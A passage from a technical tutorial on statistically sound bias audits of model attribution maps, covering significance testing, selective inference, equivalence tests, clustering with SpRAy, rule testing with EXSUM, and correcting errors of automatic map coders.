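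The significant differences also need careful interpretation, because they may reflect details that the network memorised about particular patients. The network had learned to separate these same groups, and the researchers made maps for the full dataset, including the scans it was trained on. Maps of the held-out scans in each cross-validation round would have been a fairer test.

The study did not correct for all of its image texture comparisons. The researchers measured 94 features in each of four regions, 376 in total, and followed up those with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the groups did not differ, about 19 would pass by chance. After a correction in the follow-up tests, eight features still differed between patients with both conditions and patients with neither. A Bonferroni correction for all 376 would require a p-value below 0.00013, and the reported effects are too small to reach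 it. Two of the eight features have the same medians and spreads as each other in both groups, so they are hardly separate findings.

### Five groups, five data points

More images do not always give a test more power. Djoumessi and Berens examined whether the model's sensitivity in an ethnic group was related to how closely that group's maps resembled those of the other groups. With Score-CAM, the rank correlation was −0.80, so groups with higher sensitivity tended to have maps that were less like the others. The researchers note that the correlation was not significant and that five groups were too few for meaningful evidence.

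The exact p-value comes from listing every possible ranking. Five groups can appear in $5! = 120$ orders, and 16 of these give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, or 0.80 or higher:

$$p = \frac{16}{120} \approx 0.13.$$

This calculation uses only the five group scores, not the thousands of images behind them. Adding images would make each score more precise but would not increase the number of scores. With five groups, a correlation of ±0.90 has a p-value of 10/120, or 0.08, and only a perfect ranking, at 2/120 or 0.02, can be significant. A correlation of about −0.8 would need at least seven groups to be significant.

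An auditor who wants to use all the images has to ask about individual patients instead of groups, such as whether the model is more likely to miss the disease when a patient's map is unusual for their disease grade. This test requires maps of the missed cases, which Djoumessi and Berens excluded.

### Testing a region that the map selected

Sometimes an auditor does not fix a region in advance, but tests whichever region the map highlights. An ordinary test is then biased, because the map may have selected the region for the same chance features that the test measures. For a simple illustration, suppose that a method highlights a region only if it is brighter than the same region of a reference image by at least two standard errors. An auditor who finds a difference of 2.3 standard errors would calculate a one-sided p-value of 0.011. But every highlighted region exceeds 2, so the right comparison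 is with other regions that passed the same threshold:

$$\Pr(Z \ge 2.3 \mid Z \ge 2) = \frac{0.0107}{0.0228} \approx 0.47.$$

A difference of 2.3 is ordinary for a highlighted region. A difference of 4 would still be significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.001.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, extended this idea, called selective inference, to convolutional networks. Their test compares the average brightness of the highlighted region $M$ with that of the same region in a reference image, where $T$ is the difference:

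$$p_{\text{selective}} = \Pr\bigl(|T| \ge |T_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; M = M_{\text{obs}}\bigr).$$

The condition restricts the comparison to images for which the network would have highlighted the same region. To find them, the researchers change the image gradually in one direction and track where the highlighted region stays the same. This is feasible because most operations in a convolutional network are linear over short stretches. (They also hold the rest of the image data fixed, which the formula above omits.)

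For one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was also 0.00, so the selective test still detected the real difference. In simulations with pure noise, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective test kept them at the intended rate. A Bonferroni correction for every region that the map could have highlighted was also valid, but it had the least power because an image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions.

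Such a test can show that a highlighted region looks different from a reference image, but not that the network relied on that region or that maps differ between groups, which is what a bias audit usually needs to show. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes a similar test, with the same limit, that compares the highlighted region with the rest of the same image. Both tests rely on a statistical model of the pixel noise. With enough data, it is easier to choose a region using half of the people and test it on the other half.

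### Variation between runs

Some attribution methods give different scores each time they run, because they use random samples. This matters when an audit reports that a protected attribute is the most important feature. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether the top-ranked feature would stay on top with unlimited sampling. If the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the condition at the 5% level is

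$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > 1.96,$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors. Suppose that sex scores 0.30 and income 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio is $0.04/0.028 = 1.4$, so the auditor cannot say that sex ranks first. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and, if the scores stayed the same, raise the ratio to 2.8.

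Goldwasser and Hooker applied the test to SHAP scores for a neural network trained on the German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. At the 5% level, the test failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the borrowers they examined. Goldwasser and Hooker warn against adding samples until the ranking becomes significant, because repeated checks raise the error rate. One of their algorithms uses a test designed for repeated checks, and another discards the old samples for the two features being compared and draws new ones.

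This test covers only the noise from computing the scores, which more computing time can remove. It does not measure how much scores vary between applicants or between trained models. An auditor who runs SHAP ten times for each of 100 applicants should average the ten runs and count 100 observations, not 1,000.

Training adds another source of variation, because a network's starting weights and the order of its training data are usually random. Djoumessi and Berens trained their model three times. The overall Score-CAM consistency scores had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 across the three runs, so retraining seems to have little effect on the scores. These figures do not include the uncertainty from the limited number of patients. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times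 the estimate.

An auditor of one deployed model can ignore this variation, but testing a claim about a training method or dataset requires several models. Tong and Kagal trained one classifier for each sex ratio, so even 2,500 maps from each classifier would show only that two particular classifiers differ. To attribute the difference to the training photographs, they would have to train several classifiers at each ratio and treat each as one observation.

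### When no significant difference appears

A non-significant result does not show that a model treats groups alike. The comparison of the doctor and nurse maps gave a p-value of 0.43, but the interval included a ten-point difference. Ahmadi and colleagues likewise warn against taking weak or absent effects as evidence of no difference in their smallest group, 46 people with Lewy bodies but no Alzheimer's disease.

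P-values are also a poor guide to the size of a difference. In Talukdar and colleagues' results, one model and attribution method had a gap of 0.11 standard deviations between the best and worst groups and a p-value of 0.041, while another model and method had a gap of 0.24 and a p-value of 0.10. The p-values come from a test of all eight groups together, while each gap compares only two. A reader who looked only at significance at the 0.05 level would overlook the larger gap.

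To support a claim that groups are alike, an auditor can use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, such as five percentage points, and then tests separately whether the difference is below +5 and above −5. Both tests reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. For the doctor and nurse maps, that interval runs from −3 to +9 points, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

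Showing equivalence often takes a lot of data. If both classifiers produced biased-looking maps 17.5% of the time, showing with 80% power that their rates differ by less than five points would take about 990 maps from each. If the true rates were 19% and 16%, it would take about 4,500 from each, because the true difference would be only two points below the margin. With very large samples, a difference can be both significant and equivalent. For example, a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points excludes zero but is well within a five-point margin.

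Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the test according to who conducts the audit. For an outside auditor who wants to show that a model is unfair, the null hypothesis is that any unfairness is within a tolerated limit. A company that wants to show its own model is fair can reverse the hypotheses. It must then provide evidence that any unfairness is within the limit, which is harder to do with a small sample.

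An auditor can claim that all groups are equivalent only if every pair of groups passes the equivalence test, so the auditor can test each pair at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Setting the equivalence margin is a judgement about harm. For error rates, people can debate how many extra missed diagnoses are tolerable. A margin for map similarity is harder to defend because nobody knows how much harm a given drop in similarity causes. An equivalence test on maps would also support only the claim that the maps are alike, so the error rates need their own test.

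## Inspecting whole datasets

Some of these tests need more maps than people can comfortably read. At 30 seconds each, the 5,000 maps needed to compare rates of 19% and 16% would take one reader about 42 hours. When someone reads maps one by one, the result also depends on their perception and knowledge of the subject. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) call this investigator bias in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. TCAV does not remove this bias, because someone has to choose the concepts.

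Software can do most of the reading by scoring named regions in every map, grouping similar maps, or testing a written rule on every example.

### Scoring named regions

To score regions, an auditor divides each input into named parts, such as hair, eyes and clothing, and computes the share of the attribution that falls on each:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\,A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attribution at a pixel, with no negative values, and $B_{ij}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere.

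Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, applied this measure to a network that predicts 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA. They kept 10,458 test photographs of people facing the camera, so that the same mask would fit every face, and drew each mask where they expected the evidence for an attribute to be. They then made Grad-CAM maps of whichever answer the network gave, "present" or "absent". They compared an ordinary, unbalanced network with a balanced one, whose training gave extra weight to the rarer answer for each attribute. The table shows the average share of attribution inside the mask:

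| Attribute | Training photographs with it | Unbalanced, "present" | Unbalanced, "absent" | Balanced, "present" | Balanced, "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 42% | 99% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Earrings | 19% | 70% | 13% | 69% | 40% |
| Bangs | 15% | 76% | 1% | 70% | 73% |
| Necktie | 7% | 81% | 0.2% | 79% | 22% |
| Eyeglasses | 7% | 71% | 0.1% | 77% | 57% |
| Young | 78% | 33% | 96% | 73% | 90% |

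The unbalanced network's maps highlighted the expected region when it gave the rarer answer, but seldom when it gave the common one. This was also true for "Young", where the common answer is "present" rather than "absent", so the pattern is not just a difference between presence and absence. Zhang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the network was trained on far more examples of the common answers and made fewer errors on them. They conclude that the network based its common answers almost entirely on the corners of the image or on a constant that its last layer adds to every score.

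However, a network may still use a region whose share is near zero. The unbalanced network missed only 1.8% of the faces with glasses and wrongly reported glasses on 0.2% of the others, so it almost certainly used the area around the eyes. If "no glasses" is its default answer, a face without glasses contains nothing to override that default, so the map has nothing to highlight. Zhang and colleagues also gave blank maps a score of zero, so a low average can mean either that many maps were blank or that the attribution fell elsewhere. An auditor should count blank maps separately to distinguish the two.

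The earrings result is a useful lead for a bias audit. When the balanced network predicted "no earrings", only 40% of the attribution fell around the ears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network also used parts of the face that indicate a person's sex, which correlates with wearing earrings. Hiding those parts and measuring the change in the output would test this.

Region scores depend heavily on the attribution method. For faces that the unbalanced network classified as attractive, 95% of the attribution fell on the head with Grad-CAM but only 6% with its variant Grad-CAM++. An auditor who used different methods for different groups, or switched methods partway through, could find differences that come from the methods rather than the network.

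A region's share of the attribution also depends on its size. Suppose hair covers 30% of the average photograph of a woman and 10% of the average photograph of a man. A map that assigns equal attribution to every pixel would give hair three times as large a share for women as for men. Dividing the attribution share by the area share gives 1 for both sexes. This correction matters most when software outlines the regions separately in each photograph, as it must when people are not all facing the camera.

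### Clustering the maps

Region scoring requires an auditor to name the regions in advance. Clustering does not, because it groups maps by their overall similarity and leaves the naming until afterwards. The best-known version is Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It works as follows:

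1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest, such as all the photographs labelled "nurse".
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a similarity graph. The link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ can have the weight $s_{ij} = \exp\bigl(-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Analysts often keep only the links between near neighbours.
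4. Put the weights in a matrix $S$ and the sum of each row in a diagonal matrix $D$. Compute the smallest eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and their eigenvectors.
5. Look for an eigengap, a large jump from one eigenvalue to the next. If $k$ small eigenvalues come before the jump, the maps probably form $k$ clusters.
6. Use each map's entries in the first $k$ eigenvectors as its coordinates, and group the maps with a standard clustering algorithm.
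7. Inspect a few maps from each cluster and describe what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used to compare image classifiers. An older type of classifier was good at recognising horses, but some of its attribution maps highlighted a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When they cut the tag out, the score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

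The researchers had already found the tag by reading individual maps. SpRAy then sorted all the horse photographs into four clusters. The maps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and those in the remaining two highlighted the tag. The tag maps were split between two clusters because the tag appeared in different places in upright and wide pictures, and the method compares maps position by position.

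SpRAy also found a fault that the researchers had missed when they read maps for all 20 classes. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to make each picture square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

### From clusters to group labels

If clusters correspond to groups of people, they might replace missing group labels. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters a network's heatmaps and combines each cluster with the class label to form inferred groups, such as "blond, cluster 2". It then retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each inferred group.

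On CelebA, where hair colour was the label and sex the misleading signal, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 41.1% to 84.4%. Retraining with the true group labels gave 86.9%. Clustering the network's internal features instead of its heatmaps gave 83.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on attribution.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions and checked the labels themselves. Apart from one small medical collection, each of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only 10 in each rare group. In the "symmetric" version each class had a rare group, and in the "asymmetric" version only one class did. The last column shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group had the correct label:

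| Task | Misleading signal | Correct labels in the rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10, 9 of 11 |
| Brightness of a square, asymmetric | Brightness of the background | 9 of 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Boldness of a watermark | 6 of 30, 7 of 12 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Boldness of a watermark | No usable labels |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 8 of 11, no usable labels for the other class |
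| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 9 of 11 |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | No usable labels |

SpRAy worked well for the brightness of a background and failed completely for gender. Its labels were least accurate for images of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, where 6 of 30 (20%) were correct. Overall accuracy would have hidden this failure, because the counts imply that 964 of the 1,000 labels in that dataset were right. Assigning every image to the larger group in its class would have got 980 right.

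The failure with gender does not seem to come from the networks ignoring it. Their accuracy was 80% and 87% on the whole test sets but 38% and 41% in the groups where they did worst.

Even the successes took a lot of human work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and knew which signal they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. How clear the heatmaps looked to a person was not a reliable guide to how well they clustered.

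*ExMap* reports a much better result for gender, but the two studies measured different things. Chakraborty and colleagues judged the inferred groups by the accuracy of the retrained network, which can improve even if the groups do not match men and women. They also had 182 blond men in their validation data, while Delzer and Bender had 10 people in each of their rare groups.

### Why rare groups and diffuse traits are hard

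A small calculation shows why rare groups can disappear. Suppose a class has 500 maps of two kinds, with a similarity of 1 between maps of the same kind and 0.1 between maps of different kinds. The first three eigenvalues are:

| Sizes of the two groups | First | Second | Third | Largest jump suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 250 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | Two clusters |
| 490 and 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | One cluster |

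The maps are equally distinct in both cases. But each map in the rare group has 490 weak links to the large group, and their total weight of 49 exceeds the total weight of 10 for links to its own group. Keeping only each map's nearest neighbours helps, unless the number kept is larger than the rare group.

Clustering has trouble with diffuse traits because the distance between two maps adds up every difference between them. Gender shows in the hair, eyebrows, jaw, beard and make-up, and a network may use the beard for one man and the jaw for another. Suppose a difference in background adds 1.0 to the squared distance, while a difference in gender adds 0.2. A man and a woman photographed against the same wall will then have more similar maps than two women against different walls. Something similar happened to Delzer and Bender, who often found CelebA faces grouped by background colour. In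 the tissue samples, the few images with a black bar across them formed a more obvious cluster than those with the colour cast.

These problems matter less to an auditor who already has group labels. The auditor can check whether women are overrepresented in any cluster, so the clusters don't need to separate men from women. If women make up 40% of the photographs but 70% of one cluster, that cluster's maps are worth examining. This check is exploratory, because searching many clusters will turn up some imbalance by chance.

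### Stating a rule and testing it

A reader who has inspected a few maps usually comes away with a general belief, such as "the model ignores names". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, turn such beliefs into rules that software can test on a whole dataset. A rule has two parts: a condition that selects certain words, and a range in which their attribution scores should fall. Three measures describe how good it is:

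- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- Sharpness measures how narrow the range is. For a fixed range, it is roughly the share of all words in the dataset whose scores fall outside it.

Validity means little without sharpness, because a rule that allows any score is always right.

In one example, a film review classifier gave the word "memorable" a SHAP score of 0.48. A reader might infer that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. This rule covered 1.6% of words and was right for only 3.1% of them. The predicted range had to be widened to between −0.01 and 1 for the rule to be right 90% of the time. A range that wide tells the reader little more than that positive words rarely make the classifier's prediction more negative.

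Names are more relevant to a bias audit because they can signal sex or ethnicity. Zhou and colleagues first noticed that several names of actors and directors had positive scores. When they tested more sentences, most names had small scores, either positive or negative. About 91% of the scores for names fell between −0.06 and 0.10, but so did the scores for most other words.

The same method works for identity words. Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim that a toxicity classifier ignores religion. The rule is that any word naming a religious group has an attribution between −0.05 and 0.05. The test set has 1,000 comments of 25 words each, and 500 of the 25,000 words name a religious group, so coverage is 2%. The scores of 70% of all words fall in the range, so sharpness is 30%. The results are:

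| Group named | Words | Scores in the range | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Jews | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Muslims | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| All | 500 | 410 | 82% |

The rule fails for words that name Muslims, despite an overall validity of 82%. Scores for these words fall in the range 59% of the time, compared with 70% for a random word. An auditor should therefore calculate validity for each group and read the comments that break the rule. These comments may contain more hostile language than the others, which could change how the classifier uses the identity word. Swapping the group named in each comment would separate the effect of the word from that of its context.

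Zhou and colleagues wrote their rules using one set of sentences and tested them on another, so an auditor can tell how much the rules explain. For the film reviews, they used 300 sentences to write nine rules, which together covered every word. On the other 1,910 sentences, the rules were right 89.4% of the time, but their ranges were so wide that a random score would have been right about 74% of the time, so they provide only a modest understanding. Writing each set of rules took about three hours.

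### Errors of the automatic coder

Software that decides whether a map shows a pattern can make more mistakes for one group than another. Suppose an auditor asks how often a classifier's maps highlight hair, using face-parsing software to outline the hair. Human readers would say "yes" for 40% of the maps of both men and women. The software recognises 95% of these cases for women but only 75% for men, because it often misses very short hair. It also wrongly says "yes" for 5% of the remaining maps of each sex. It therefore reports rates of

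$$0.95 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 41\%$$

for women and

$$0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 33\%$$

for men. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the software. With 5,000 maps of each sex, its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 10 points, so adding maps only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The software agrees with human readers on 91% of the maps overall. An auditor might accept that figure and miss that agreement is 95% for women but 87% for men. Validation should therefore use a random sample from each group, including wrong predictions, and the readers should not see the software's answers.

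The same sample can correct the result. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ be the software's rate for all of a group's maps, and let $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{s}$ be the readers' rate and the software's rate for the maps that people read. The corrected rate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{s}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{h} - \bar{s}).$$

If people read 200 maps of men and mark 80 "yes", while the software marks 66 "yes", the correction is $40\% - 33\% = 7$ points, which raises the men's rate from 33% to 40%. For women, the readers mark 80 of 200 maps "yes" and the software marks 82, so the correction lowers the women's rate from 41% to 40% and removes the false gap between men and women.

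The correction adds uncertainty because it comes from a small sample. In this example, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±6 points, compared with ±10 points using only the 400 maps that people read. Having software read 10,000 maps therefore helps, but much less than one would expect from 25 times as many maps. To narrow the interval further, the auditor would need better software or more maps read by people.

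A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, could replace the face-parsing software and would be more flexible. The auditor would give it each map and the coding rules and ask for a "yes", a "no" or "unclear". Because the input also includes the photograph, the model may base its answers on that instead of the map. The auditor can test for this by laying some maps over the wrong photographs and checking whether the answers still match the maps. The model also needs the same validation in each group as any other coder.

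### Software and computing cost

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for finding misleading signals in medical images into one toolkit. The methods include SpRAy and a measure of how much Grad-CAM maps overlap with chosen regions. The researchers benchmarked 13 of the methods, which work from a network's internal representation of each image without needing its gradients.

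The researchers' most useful result for an auditor is a check for false alarms. They ran 12 of the methods on artificial data that contained no misleading signal, and three gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms, but it also missed a weak planted signal that only five methods detected. On one set of chest X-rays, between six and eight of 13 methods detected information about sex. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five of 10. Such information may be present in a network without affecting its diagnoses.

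A permutation test can check a whole procedure in the same way if the auditor repeats every step, including any search for interesting clusters, after each shuffle.

Computing the maps is usually cheaper than reading them. Suppose a computer can run a network 200 times a second and a person needs 30 seconds per map. For 10,000 photographs, the costs are:

| Task | Runs of the network per map | Time for 10,000 maps |
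|---|---|---|
| Input gradient or Grad-CAM | 1 | 50 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 83 minutes |
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 197 | 2.7 hours |
| Reading by one person | – | 83 hours |

Inspecting a whole dataset can still be impractical with a large model or a slower method. Zhang and colleagues also planned to include FullGrad, but the available software was too slow for their dataset.

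Clustering many maps takes a lot of computation and memory because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of maps. The 19,867 validation images in CelebA have about 395 million pairwise similarities, which take up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The 162,770 training images would need 106 gigabytes. Storing only the links between near neighbours avoids most of this storage. Shrinking each map from 224 to 28 pixels wide also cuts the number of values to compare by a factor of 64, but loses some detail.

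### A full audit in order

These methods fit together in a sequence. Take an audit that asks whether a classifier of doctors and nurses relies on hair more for women than for men:

1. Explore. Inspect about 50 randomly chosen maps as the exploratory sample, and cluster a few thousand others to look for patterns that people might miss.
2. Write a rule. For example, a map of the "nurse" score highlights hair if the hair's share of the attribution is at least twice its share of the area. The hypothesis is that the rule holds for more women than men with the same occupation.
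3. Build the automatic scorer. Choose the software that outlines hair, decide how to treat headscarves, surgical caps and blank maps, and adjust the settings using only the exploratory photographs.
4. Validate the scorer. Once two readers agree well enough on new maps for men and women in each occupation, compare their answers with the software's in each group.
5. Fix the plan. Besides the usual details of a confirmatory test, record the software version and the correction for its errors.
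6. Run the confirmatory test on fresh photographs. Score all of them, correct each group's rate using a random subset that people have read, and include the uncertainty of that correction in the interval.

If the scorer performs badly for one group in step 4, the auditor can improve it and validate it again on new maps. If no version works well enough for every group, it is better to have people read a smaller random sample and accept a wider interval.
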